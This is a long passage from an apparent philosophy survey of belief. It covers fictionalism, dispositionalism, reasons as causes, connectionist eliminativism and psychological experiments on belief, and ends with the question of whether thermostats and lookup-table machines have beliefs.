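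Fictionalism differs from instrumentalism about what belief ascriptions mean. For a soft instrumentalist, "she believes it will rain" is literally true if ascribing that belief is the best way to predict her. Toon thinks the sentence means what Fodor takes it to mean, but that the neighbour isn't asserting it. In *Inner World as a Useful Fiction*, an interview with Mölder (2023), Toon suggests that instrumentalists underrate how much our language depends on the idea of an inner world.

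Toon does not think that "she believes it will rain" is short for "according to folk psychology, she believes it will rain". That reading would make the sentence a remark about a theory. It would imply that if Freud had never written, and folk psychology had never included unconscious desires, every ascription of an unconscious desire would have been false, even if the people concerned had been exactly the same.

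An obvious objection is that we don't feel as if we are pretending. Toon answers that people often fail to notice familiar metaphors, and that we treat some questions about beliefs as silly, such as whether John's belief about planes is to the left of his desire to go to Madrid. Toon also thinks that people would go on ascribing beliefs even if they learned that there were no such states inside anyone. That may be true of an ordinary discovery about the brain, but if we learned that a friend was one of the puppets that Martians control from a distance, most of us would stop saying that he believed anything.

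*Folk psychology as collective imagination* (2025) recasts the pretence in Toon's proposal as a shared practice that can become embedded in habits and surroundings, which might also explain why individual speakers don't notice it. *Mental fictionalism and the dangers of Cartesian apologia* objects to Toon's claim that we can't avoid telling the story of an inner world, on the grounds that people have talked about the states we now call mental for much longer, and in many more places, than they have had a concept of the mind. If so, the metaphor of an inner world isn't inevitable, but we could still be using it.

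### Does pretending require beliefs?

The most serious objection is that fictionalism presupposes what it denies. Pretending that Italy is a boot seems to require imagining that it is while believing that it isn't. Toon thinks this is more troubling than the critics' charge that Churchland needs beliefs to assert his view, because the fictionalist's view is itself about pretending.

Toon replies that pretence is a public activity with rules, like promising. An actor near the end of a long tour of *An Inspector Calls* may be planning his weekend while he speaks his lines. He is still pretending to be Inspector Goole, even though he isn't imagining that he is Goole. He may even believe some of what Goole says.

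The example shows that one can pretend without imagining anything at the time. But suppose that another actor has gone mad and thinks he really is Goole. He says the same lines, yet he isn't pretending, and the natural explanation is that the two men have different beliefs. Because Toon accepts that there are patterns in conduct, he could point instead to what the actors do after the play, when only one of them goes home to his family. But Toon then has to describe the difference without saying that one of the actors *knows* he is in a play, or his account will be circular.

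He also has to explain how words get their meaning without appealing to the thoughts of the people who use them. He favours the view that they get it from social norms. A screwdriver is for turning screws because of how people use screwdrivers and correct one another's use of them, and sounds and marks might get their functions in the same way. In the interview, he says the disadvantage he feels most strongly is his reliance on this disputed theory of meaning.

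Toon relies on the same theory to argue that inner representations are a fiction. In 2016 he left open whether people have them, but he later argued that the idea makes no sense taken literally, because maps and sentences represent things by convention and there are no conventions inside the head. Horst made much the same objection to Fodor. Toon allows that scientists might give inner representation a technical meaning that avoids this problem, so he hasn't ruled out Fodor's theory. But he questions whether the states they found would be what we ordinarily call beliefs.

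### Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism

If a pattern in Tom's conduct is enough to make the pretence appropriate, one might say that having the belief is just having the pattern. Schwitzgebel (2002) takes roughly this view in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, but he doesn't restrict the pattern to conduct. He starts from Gilbert Ryle's account of belief and adds dispositions to feel things and to draw conclusions. The woman who expects rain, for example, is disposed to infer that the match will be off.

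Schwitzgebel (2013) argues in *A dispositional approach to attitudes* that to have an attitude is mainly to match a stereotype closely enough and in the right respects. The stereotype consists of the dispositions that ordinary people regard as characteristic of someone with that attitude. Because it comes from ordinary people and not from a theory of rational agents, it can include common mistakes, so Stich's complaint that Dennett makes people too rational doesn't apply to this account. The Zen monk who prefers no bet to any other is not a problem for it either, as long as some things would surprise him.

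Schwitzgebel describes a sceptic who claims to have suspended all belief but leaps aside when a runaway carriage comes towards him. For Schwitzgebel, being disposed to leap is part of believing that the carriage is coming, so the sceptic has at least some of the dispositions that make up the belief, though he may lack the others. Schwitzgebel calls such cases in-between believing, because it isn't quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that he lacks it.

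More familiar cases involve prejudice. Imagine a lecturer who says that women are as good at mathematics as men. Her dispositions are mixed:

- she says it sincerely, defends it with good evidence and is indignant when a colleague denies it;
- she concludes from it that her department should be hiring more women;
- she is nevertheless surprised when a woman gives the best answer in a seminar;
- she checks women's proofs more carefully than men's, without noticing that she does.

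Fodor would ask whether she has a symbol with the right meaning in her belief box. He could say that she does, and explain her other reactions by habit or by a second symbol with the opposite meaning. On Schwitzgebel's account, once we know all her dispositions, there is nothing more to discover. She matches the stereotype only partly. We might reasonably say that she believes in equality when we want to predict what she will write in an article, but not when we are deciding who should mark the exams.

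A single degree of belief can't represent both the lecturer's confident answer and her surprise in the seminar. If she were half sure, with a degree of belief of 0.5, she would hesitate when asked, but she doesn't hesitate at all.

In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore (2023) identifies in-between believing as Schwitzgebel's main argument for his account. It is a good argument against anyone who insists that the lecturer either has the belief or lacks it, but a realist needn't insist on that. A realist may also be able to explain why her dispositions divide where they do. Perhaps her considered statements depend on one stored representation and her quick reactions on another. A stereotype describes which dispositions usually go together, but it doesn't explain why hers don't. Some critics also cite psychological evidence against Schwitzgebel's account.

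In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel replies that representationalists commit themselves to too much about how the mind is organised. He objects, among other things, that they have trouble specifying which representation is involved. The woman might have taken her umbrella because of an inner sentence that means "it will rain", "it will rain before six" or "the forecast is usually right", and a dispositionalist doesn't have to choose between them.

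Schwitzgebel calls his account superficial because it identifies belief with a surface pattern rather than with whatever causes the pattern. It is still a kind of realism, though not Fodor's, because whether the woman matches the stereotype is a fact about her, just as a glass is fragile whether or not anyone thinks so. The ascription is true if she matches the stereotype well enough, and its truth doesn't require a separate inner state. In cases like the lecturer's, the ascription may be neither quite true nor quite false.

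The neighbour's "because" would then resemble the one in "the glass broke because it was fragile". We learn from this explanation that the glass didn't break merely because someone hit it hard enough to break any glass, but we don't learn what in the glass gave way. Similarly, the neighbour can correctly rule out that the woman took her umbrella merely out of habit, without having identified anything in her head that moved her hand.

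## Whether beliefs must be separate inner causes

When the woman had several reasons for what she did, the neighbour's "because" seems to mean more than the one in "the glass broke because it was fragile". Suppose she expects rain and wants to stay dry, but she also borrowed the umbrella from a friend she will see at lunch. Either reason would make sense of her taking it, but she may have acted on only one of them. If so, the neighbour is wrong if he names the other.

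### Having a reason and acting on it

Donald Davidson built an argument on cases like this in "Actions, Reasons and Causes" (1963). According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes. They thought "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not name a cause of his kneeling. Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus.

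Davidson took a person's reason for an act to consist of an attitude in favour of something, such as a desire or a sense of duty, and a belief that the act would bring it about. Someone can have both and perform the act, but not for that reason. In one example, you poison Charles. You want to save him pain, but you also want him out of the way, and you may be wrong about which motive made you do it. Since both motives make sense of the poisoning, something else must distinguish the one you acted on. Davidson argued that the best available account of the difference was that one motive caused the act and the other did not.

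Some philosophers argued that reasons can't cause acts, because causes must fall under laws and no strict law connects reasons with acts. Davidson replied that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* may cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. No law connects events reported on those pages, but some law covers the same events under other descriptions. Similarly, the laws that cover our acts might refer only to neurons or chemicals. Davidson could therefore hold that reasons are causes without expecting brain scientists to sort those causes into beliefs and desires.

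Some philosophers still look for an alternative to Davidson's answer. *Reasons for Action* (2011) proposes a "minimal and formal" account of how we explain actions, arguing that his answer has made it hard to see what part the agent's own reasons play.

Davidson's argument is awkward for anyone who thinks beliefs are abstracta, because an interpreter who works out what the woman believes and wants will ascribe both reasons to her, and both fit what she did. The interpreter can try to separate them by asking what she would have done in other circumstances, such as whether she would have put the umbrella back if the friend had phoned to cancel lunch.

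*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) describes a case where this test gives the wrong answer. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. She goes there only because she wants to talk to the assistant. But if she had lacked that wish, the wish to send e-mail would have become active and she would have gone anyway. So a person can act because of a certain wish even if she would have done the same thing without it.

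### A flask of boiling water

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed that a property can explain an effect without producing it. Suppose that water boils in a sealed glass flask and the flask cracks. Certain molecules produced the crack by hitting the glass hard enough at one point. The temperature of the water made it almost certain that some molecules would hit the glass that hard, and if these had missed, others would have broken it. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the crack, and they call an explanation that cites it a program explanation. Such an explanation gives us information that we can't get by tracing the molecules that actually broke the glass, because it covers the many other ways in which the glass could have broken.

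A belief could explain an act in the same way. A particular series of events in the woman's brain moved her arm, but given what she believed and wanted, some such series was bound to occur. So her belief that it would rain could explain why she took the umbrella, even if the belief were an abstractum.

The flask example needs an addition to cover cases where someone has two reasons. Suppose someone hits the flask with a hammer just before the water would have cracked it. The water was hot enough to guarantee a crack, but the flask broke because of the hammer. So the temperature explains a crack only if the glass broke through the kind of impact that the temperature made likely. In the same way, the woman's wish to return the umbrella explains her taking it only if her arm moved through the kind of process by which that wish leads to action. It must therefore be possible to tell, on a given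 occasion, which of her reasons the process in her brain belongs to. This could be possible even if she didn't store each belief separately, but not if her reasons were completely mixed together at every stage.

Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument raises a different problem. If events in the brain are enough to move the arm, the belief seems to have nothing left to cause, and it would be strange if every act had two complete causes. Jackson and Pettit accept that a programming property does not itself produce the effect, but hold that it is still relevant. Bliss and Fernandez (2010), in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, argue that Jackson and Pettit's account covers only a limited range of explanations in sciences such as psychology, because it works for higher-level properties but not for higher-order ones. As philosophers usually draw the distinction, a higher-level property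 belongs to a whole and not to its parts, as hardness belongs to a diamond and not to its atoms. A higher-order property is the property of having some other property that plays a certain role. Many philosophers think that believing something is just having some state that plays the right role. If so, program explanation may not be able to show that beliefs explain what people do.

### Changing a belief to see what happens

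On James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, X is, roughly, a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. This definition doesn't require identifying what physically produces the effect. If the neighbour tells the woman that the forecast was for another town, and she puts the umbrella back, this is evidence that her belief was a cause. It would not be evidence if he had shouted the news from a burning house and she had dropped the umbrella to run and help him, because his shouting would have affected what she did without going through that belief.

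Interventionists can also deal with Alice, but they have to describe what happened to her in more detail. Let T be 1 if she wants to talk to her assistant and M be 1 if she wants to send e-mail. Let t and m be 1 if the corresponding wish becomes active when she decides, and let G be 1 if she goes to the office. If the wish to send e-mail becomes active only when the other wish doesn't, then:

t = T

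m = M × (1 − t)

G = 1 if t = 1 or m = 1, and otherwise G = 0

Alice has both wishes, so t = 1, m = 0 and G = 1. If we change T to 0 and let the other variables follow, t becomes 0 and m becomes 1, so she still goes. But if we hold m at its actual value of 0 and change T to 0, G becomes 0, so her wish to talk to the assistant was a cause of her going. If we hold t at its actual value of 1, changing M to 0 makes no difference, so her wish to send e-mail was not a cause.

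Davidson would want this verdict, but we could reach it only by including t and m. If we knew only that Alice had two wishes and went to the office, we could not tell which wish moved her. Some further fact about Alice that day must make t equal to 1 and m equal to 0. That fact might be about how she made up her mind, such as what she was attending to, rather than how her brain stores her wishes.

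It may seem impossible to intervene on an abstractum, since we can't take hold of it. But consider again the rod with a 2 kg weight at the left end and a 6 kg weight at the right end, 40 cm away, which balances on a finger 30 cm from the left. We can move its centre of gravity to 35 cm by sliding the 2 kg weight to the 20 cm mark. We can also do it by leaving the weights at the ends and changing them to 1 kg and 7 kg, because (1 × 0 + 7 × 40) / 8 = 35. Either way, the rod tips to the right. If we multiply each weight by its distance from the finger, the difference between the two sides is also the same:

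sliding the weight: 6 × 10 − 2 × 10 = 40

changing the weights: 7 × 10 − 1 × 30 = 40

As long as the total weight stays at 8 kg, it doesn't matter how we moved the centre of gravity. One could object that we intervened on the weights and not on the centre of gravity. Woodward later relaxed his definition of an intervention so that, if a quantity depends on others by definition or because they make it up, an intervention on it may change them as well.

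For some calculated quantities, however, the same change can have different effects. Philosophers of science often give the example of total cholesterol, which includes a kind that seems to promote heart disease and another that may protect against it. If we raise the total by 20 units, the effect on a patient's heart depends on which kind we add.

To test whether belief is more like the centre of gravity or total cholesterol, we could change the woman's belief about rain in different ways, by showing her a new forecast, letting her look at the sky or having a friend tell her that it will stay dry. If she leaves the umbrella at home each time, her belief behaves like the centre of gravity and counts as a cause, whether or not it is a separate state. But if the forecast changes only what she says about rain, and looking at the sky changes only what she carries, then "her belief about rain"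 names several things with different effects, as "total cholesterol" does.

### Does it matter what a belief is about?

When the neighbour changes the woman's mind, he changes both the content of her belief and the state of her brain. Fred Dretske worried that only the brain state affects what she does. *It Is What You Think* (Lalor 1997) reports that he illustrated the worry with a brick that breaks a window. The fact that the brick was made in Hoboken has no effect on the window. Likewise, a shopkeeper accepts a $20 note because of how it looks, and a good forgery would buy just as much.

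Dretske answered that the content of a brain event can't explain why it caused a particular movement, but can help to explain why events of that kind came to cause movements of that kind. An animal may run whenever it is in a certain inner state because, in its own past or that of its ancestors, the state indicated danger. Dennett agreed that meanings do not cause things directly, and thought that learning and evolution could keep them matched to the brain structures that do. This is hard to reconcile with his "Free Lunch" example, in which the meaning of a sign draws a crowd, unless the meaning does so only indirectly.

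Lalor thinks Dretske and Dennett both conceded too much by assuming that the causal powers of a mental state depend only on what is in the head. In his example, a man wants briquettes for his grill but does not know what they are made of, so he finds a dealer in the phone book and relies on the dealer to sell him the right thing. If people in his community had used the word "briquettes" for something else, the same efforts would have brought him something else. This is a good reason to mention briquettes when we explain what he came home with. It is less clear that we need to mention them to explain why his hand reached for the phone book, since it would have done so even if the word had meant something else.

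### Sixteen sentences in a network

Alice's two wishes can explain different acts only if they can operate separately. Ramsey and colleagues asked what would follow if nothing in the brain were separate in this way. They hold that folk psychology commits people to three claims about beliefs, which they together call propositional modularity:

- beliefs have content;
- beliefs cause other beliefs and behaviour;
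- beliefs are functionally discrete, so that a person can gain or lose one at a time, and one can be active while another is idle.

For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on what he knew about the hotel, the train, or both. Folk psychologists assume that there is usually a fact about which of these he relied on.

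Earlier models of memory mostly fitted this assumption. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to concepts. A psychologist can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the other propositions, and can check whether a particular search of the memory reached that node.

Ramsey and colleagues built a network that works differently. They trained Network A to judge sixteen sentences, ten of them true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false, such as "Fish have legs". They coded each sentence as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for what it has:

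dogs have fur: 11000011 00001111

cats have fur: 11001100 00001111

The code for a sentence went into sixteen input units, which sent signals to four "hidden" units, which sent signals to one output unit. Each hidden unit multiplied each incoming signal by the strength of its connection, summed the results, added a fixed number called a bias, and used the total to set its level of activity. The output unit did the same with the signals from the hidden units. An output close to 1 meant "true" and one close to 0 meant "false".

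If every unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, the network had 16 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 68 connections and five biases, or 73 adjustable numbers. Backpropagation, a standard training procedure, gradually changed these numbers to reduce the network's errors. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified some sentences outside its training, such as "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

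All the sentences pass through the same four hidden units, and each connection helps with many of them, so no separate part of the network records that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues therefore thought it made no sense to ask whether the network's record of one sentence played a part on a particular occasion. They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". Adding a sentence to a semantic network would have meant adding a node, but Networks A and B differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the extra sentence. Further networks trained on slightly different lists would all correctly classify "Dogs have fur" as true, yet they would share no feature that a network theorist could use to describe them as a group. Folk psychologists, by contrast, treat people who believe that dogs have fur as alike in a respect that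 matters for prediction.

The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because backpropagation usually starts from random numbers, and two networks trained on the same sixteen sentences would probably also differ in many places. To find out what the extra sentence changes, one would have to take the trained Network A and teach it only that sentence.

Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if networks like these turned out to be the best models of human belief and memory, then beliefs would not exist. The condition is demanding, because the networks would have to describe thinking itself and not merely how neurons carry out some more sentence-like process. Ramsey and colleagues did not argue that the networks do this, and said it was too early to tell. They also accepted that someone who finds it absurd to deny that beliefs exist could use their argument to reject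 these models.

Critics tried to find the beliefs elsewhere in the network. Each sentence produces its own pattern of activity in the hidden units (for "Dogs have fur", the four levels are 21, 75, 73 and 12), and some critics suggested that this pattern might be the belief. Ramsey and colleagues answered that the pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without often thinking about it. Other critics suggested that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that all these dispositions depend on the same connections, so one can't be active while another is idle, as Clouseau's beliefs can. But they conceded that a hidden code that stored propositions separately would seriously undermine their argument. Researchers have since looked for such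 codes in much larger networks, including language models.

### What folk psychology leaves open

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, agrees that folk psychology is a theory about the inner causes of behaviour, and even that it includes something like propositional modularity. But she denies that it includes any view about how those causes are built. She thinks Ramsey and colleagues infer too quickly from the claim that no separate part of the network represents a proposition that the proposition's representation has no effects. A representation spread over many units can still have effects.

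Egan compares beliefs with the gene responsible for sickle-cell anaemia. She thinks that the gene's chemical structure is unlikely to be important in biochemistry, but that geneticists can still say that the gene causes the disease. The example is not ideal, because biochemists can identify the single change in DNA that distinguishes the sickle-cell gene from the usual one, whereas Ramsey and colleagues could not find such a definite difference in their networks. The centre of gravity would have been a better example, since it is not a part of the rod, but changing it has a definite effect.

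Her evidence about folk psychology is stronger. Children have the concepts of belief, desire and intention by the age of six or seven, but nothing suggests that they have any opinion about whether each belief corresponds to a separate structure in the brain. Social psychologists have found that adults cite beliefs, fears and character traits as causes when they explain success and failure, but not that adults share a view about the mechanism. Egan calls her reading of folk psychology minimalism. Even on this reading, she argues, if a hypnotist has complete control over a man who kills someone, the killing is not the man's intentional act, because his own beliefs and desires did not cause it.

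Martin Davies thought folk psychology requires more of the brain than this. Someone who learns that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can infer that each is unmarried. Davies held that both inferences must come from a single inner state, the person's grasp of what a bachelor is. Many networks have no such common state. In one that represents coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar, the patterns for coffee may be similar but not the same. Egan replied that people who ascribe beliefs have no view about what grasping a concept involves. Davies's argument is close to the one from systematicity, which Fodor and Pylyshyn used to question networks as models of the mind. Davies instead questioned whether we have beliefs if our brains are networks of this kind.

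Egan also corrects the story about forgetting. If Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he must also forget that he has unplugged something and that nobody can ring him. She cites Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, who described a small network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread over many connections. Representations can therefore change separately without being stored separately, and Henry's case seems to require only that his beliefs can change more or less separately.

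Clouseau's case is harder for Egan, because she agrees that folk psychologists expect an answer about which belief led him to his conclusion. But the main reason there is no such answer for Network A may be that it doesn't reason. It takes in one sentence and gives one verdict, so there is no stage at which it could use a fact about the hotel and ignore a fact about the train. A network that reached its conclusions in several steps could use one fact and not the other on a given occasion, even if it stored both in the same connections.

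Dennett's view requires even less of the brain, because if beliefs are patterns in what people do, then Alice has her beliefs whatever kind of network produces her behaviour. In a 1991 essay he also distinguished beliefs from opinions, by which he meant roughly the sentences that people have formulated and accepted. A dog can have beliefs but not opinions. People adopt and drop opinions one at a time, and Clouseau may say to himself, "The hotel is closed, so he's lying." If folk psychologists have such cases in mind when they treat beliefs as separate, we can learn little from them about beliefs that nobody has put into words.

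However, what people say to themselves doesn't always settle why they act. The man who poisons Charles may sincerely tell himself he is acting out of mercy and be wrong. Dennett could say that in some cases there is no fact about which motive the person acted on. This is plausible for Alice on an ordinary morning, when she might have no idea which of her errands made her leave the house. It is less plausible for the poisoner, because most of us think he could have acted on either motive alone, and that it matters a great deal which one he did act on.

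### Reading, lying and changing one's mind

Some philosophers think that the results of psychological research on belief favour realism. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum made this case in "Against Dispositionalism" (2018), which is mainly a criticism of Schwitzgebel. Like Fodor, they hold that believing is a relation to a structured mental representation, and they think psychologists can discover what this relation is by studying how people acquire, store and change beliefs. On their view, the behaviour that Schwitzgebel's stereotype describes is evidence of a belief but does not constitute it.

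They suggest, for instance, that people believe whatever they read or hear, at least for a moment, and reject it only afterwards, with some effort. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. In an experiment published in 1993, Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone had students read two robbery reports that scrolled across a screen, and warned them that statements in red were false. The false statements made one robber's crime sound worse and the other's sound milder. Some students also had to watch for a certain digit while they read. Students who only read then recommended prison sentences averaging about seven years when the false statements made the crime sound worse, and about six when they made it sound milder. For students who also watched for the digit, the averages were about eleven years and six.

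Gilbert concluded that the distracted students had accepted the red statements and lacked the attention to reject them. If he was right, accepting a statement and rejecting it are separate steps, and we could hardly discover this from what people typically do when they believe something. But the students may have remembered the statements and forgotten that they were red. In a preregistered study, Marion Vorms and colleagues (2022) repeated a related experiment of Gilbert's from 1990 and varied how plausible the statements were. They found no tendency to treat implausible statements as true. People may therefore accept what they read by default only when it is plausible.

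A classic experiment on belief change is by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, who published it in 1959. Students spent an hour on very dull tasks, such as turning pegs on a board. The experimenters then paid some of them $1, and others $20, to tell the next student that the tasks were enjoyable. A control group told no lie. Each group had 20 students, who later rated the tasks on a scale from −5 to +5:

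| Group | Average rating of enjoyment |
|---|---|
| No lie | −0.45 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 |
| Lied for $1 | +1.35 |

According to Festinger, a student feels an unpleasant conflict, called cognitive dissonance, when he believes both that the tasks were dull and that he told someone otherwise for almost nothing. He relieves it by changing his mind about the tasks. A student who lied for $20 has a good enough excuse, so he doesn't need to change his mind. On this account, particular beliefs clash because of their content, and the clash causes a new belief, as a realist would expect.

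In 1967 Daryl Bem offered an explanation that would suit an interpretivist better. He suggested that the students worked out what they thought of the tasks as an observer would. An observer would conclude that someone who praises a task for $1 probably liked it, but that someone paid $20 may only want the money. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper found evidence for the discomfort that Bem had left out. They gave people a harmless pill before they wrote an essay against their own views. Those who expected the pill to make them tense did not change their opinions in the usual way, presumably because they blamed the pill for how they felt.

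The standard finding in this kind of experiment is now in doubt. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported a replication in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Festinger's theory predicts that, among people who write essays against their own views, those who feel free to refuse will change their opinions more than those who feel they have little choice. The replication did not find this difference. People who wrote against their views did shift more than people who wrote on a neutral subject, so arguing for something may well change what a person thinks of it, but the replication gives little support to Festinger's explanation of why.

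### From structured representations to beliefs

Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Mandelbaum use a much wider range of evidence in "The Best Game in Town" (2023), their review of the language of thought hypothesis. They look for representations with a cluster of features, which need not all occur together. Like Fodor's symbols, these representations have parts that can be rearranged. They also apply predicates to things, include logical operators such as "not" and "if", are available for inference, and can represent abstract categories. The review finds such features in perception, in quick and automatic reasoning, and in infants and animals.

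Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012) studied automatic reasoning by showing people two premises about numbers, the second too briefly for most of them to notice. The premises might amount to "if there is a 3, there is an 8" and "there is a 3". A number then appeared, and people had to say whether it was odd or even. They answered faster than usual if the number followed from the premises, as 8 does here. They were no faster with 3 when the second premise was "there is an 8", though a simple association between 3 and 8 might be expected to work in both directions. They were also no faster with 8 after premises such as "there is a 3 or an 8" and "there is no 3", although 8 follows just as surely from these.

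The effect appeared again in a later experiment in the same paper, among people who could report nothing about the hidden premise even when they tried. Other laboratories still need to confirm it, because attempts to replicate a well-known claim that people can do sums they have not consciously seen have had mixed results. If the effect is confirmed, the brain distinguishes the "if" part of a conditional from the "then" part without conscious reasoning, which is good evidence of structure. But the failure with "or" suggests that people do not apply every logical rule automatically.

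The evidence for structure doesn't by itself show that people have the beliefs we ascribe to them. Someone in Reverberi's experiment need not believe that there is an 8. She may have had the representation for only a moment, and she wouldn't mention an 8 if we asked her what she knew. A person who watches a moving object may have a structured representation of its colour and shape without forming an opinion about either. The experiments on dissonance concern what people say they think, which is close to what we ordinarily call belief, but they don't show whether the underlying states have parts like those of a sentence. A dispositionalist can accept both sets of results as discoveries about what produces the dispositions that make up a belief.

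Neuroscientists have come closer to changing a single inner record in mice. In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues marked the cells in part of the hippocampus that were active while a mouse explored a box. The next day they put the mouse in a different box and shocked it while reactivating the marked cells with light. Back in the first box, where it had never been shocked, the mouse froze more than control animals did, but it did not do so in an unfamiliar box. The experimenters had changed how the mouse reacted to one place by acting on a group of cells, though no single cell need have represented that place by itself.

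This supports the view that an animal's brain can hold information that is spread out but can still be altered separately. But fear of a box is much simpler than Henry's belief that his keys are in the refrigerator, which he can state, reason from and give up when he finds them in his jacket. To show that this belief is a separate inner cause, researchers would need to change something in his brain and find that his answers, his inferences and his search for the keys all changed together, while his other beliefs stayed much the same.

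## What each view says of thermostats, lookup tables and language models

Nobody yet knows enough about Henry's brain to carry out this test. Engineers do know how every part of a thermostat works, yet philosophers still disagree about whether it has beliefs. They must therefore disagree about what a belief is, and in particular about whether the right behaviour is enough for having one.

### A thermostat with three beliefs

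In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) is willing to say that thermostats have beliefs. He considers one that turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the set temperature, turns it off when it is a degree warmer, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He says this thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and that its goal is for the room to be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about whether the heating is on or who won the battle of Waterloo.

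In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), John Searle called McCarthy's claim that thermostats can be said to have beliefs his favourite of the exaggerated claims people had made for computers. But McCarthy had conceded that he made the claim partly to provoke, and that one can understand a thermostat perfectly well without ascribing beliefs to it. His serious point was that we may ascribe a belief to any machine when the ascription gives us the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Doing so is useful when it helps us predict, understand or repair the machine.

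The heating in his own house illustrates the rule. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or whether the one in the furnace wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. The downstairs controller could not turn off the hot water because a valve was stuck. Thinking in terms of beliefs helped him sort the possible faults, though a plumber could have done the same by asking whether either sensor gave a false reading. Ascribing beliefs is more useful with more complicated machines. If a large shared computer won't run a user's program, it may help to ask whether the system believes that the user's quota is used up, since few people know how the system works inside.

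McCarthy proposed judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs rather than one belief at a time. A good set contains the obvious consequences of its members, changes sensibly as new information comes in and is fairly consistent. It also has the machine mostly doing what it believes will achieve its goals, and it includes no more beliefs than we need to account for what the machine does, so we ascribe none to stones. A machine then believes something if every reasonably good set includes it. By this rule, Ella believes only what both Jones and Brown ascribe to her. McCarthy expected such conflicts between good sets to be rare, by analogy with codebreakers, who almost never find two solutions to a cryptogram unless it is very short.

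McCarthy also imagined intelligent programs living in Conway's Game of Life, twelve years before Dennett used the game in *Real Patterns*. These programs could know the physics of their world completely but could not calculate its future fast enough to keep up with it. McCarthy claimed, without offering a proof, that they would need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to one another to compete or cooperate successfully.

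Dennett placed the thermostat at the bottom of a scale. In *True Believers* he objected that it has no concept of heat, so it is too much to say that it believes the room is too cold. With different attachments, the same mechanism could control the level of water in a tank. He then imagined improving it. We might give it an eye to see people shivering, an ear so that they can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to expect cold weather in Winnipeg in December. Each addition ties its inner states more closely to the temperature of the room and leaves fewer other jobs it could do equally well. Eventually we would have something with beliefs about the temperature, but Dennett thought there was no moment at which real beliefs would replace imitations.

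### Bennett's unity condition

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett sets a stricter condition for ascribing beliefs and desires to a system. They must unite some class of its behaviour that no single mechanistic generalisation unites. He calls this the unity condition, and he also recommended it to Dennett. A thermostat that closes its switch whenever it cools to 66 degrees and opens it whenever it warms to 70 fails the condition. That description covers everything it does without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal, and we can explain why it behaves this way without mentioning beliefs or desires. Bennett concludes that ascribing them to the thermostat is idle, and indeed false.

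For Bennett, a mechanistic generalisation connects one kind of sensory input with one kind of movement. It fits a sea creature that waves its tentacles at a certain chemical, but not an animal that goes after food in many ways, because evidence of food doesn't come as one kind of sight or smell. A chameleon that flicks out its tongue at a fly also seems to want the fly. Bennett expects we would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" if we learned that a simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's controlled the whole movement.

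Christopher Peacocke objected that, on Bennett's view, a creature with only one way of catching flies could not be catching them intentionally. Bennett replied that he would happily deny thoughts to a creature in which one kind of stimulus always triggers one kind of movement. But a creature with only one way of catching flies can still meet his condition if many different clues can lead it to make that movement. Davidson had taken Bennett to mean that a creature could lose its beliefs because we discovered how it worked. Bennett corrected him, saying that the condition depends on whether there is a single mechanism, whether or not we know of it.

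Bennett therefore cares about what is inside a system, though much less than Fodor does. He excludes systems that are too simple and allows for doubtful cases, but he doesn't require a believer to store sentences. Fodor would also exclude the thermostat. The bend of its metal strip can misrepresent the temperature and can close a switch, so it arguably comes close to meeting his conditions about content and causal powers. But hardly any generalisations of folk psychology are true of a thermostat. It can't, for example, combine two beliefs to reach a third.

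### A machine that looks up every answer

Thermostats do too little to show whether the right behaviour is enough for belief. A better test would be a machine that behaves exactly like a thinking person but does almost no internal processing. Block set out to describe one in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

Block began with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Judges are too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. The program had no intelligence, but Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considered a stricter standard, on which a thinking thing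 is one that can respond sensibly to any series of remarks. This standard looks hard to refute because, although someone can pretend to be in pain without feeling any, it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

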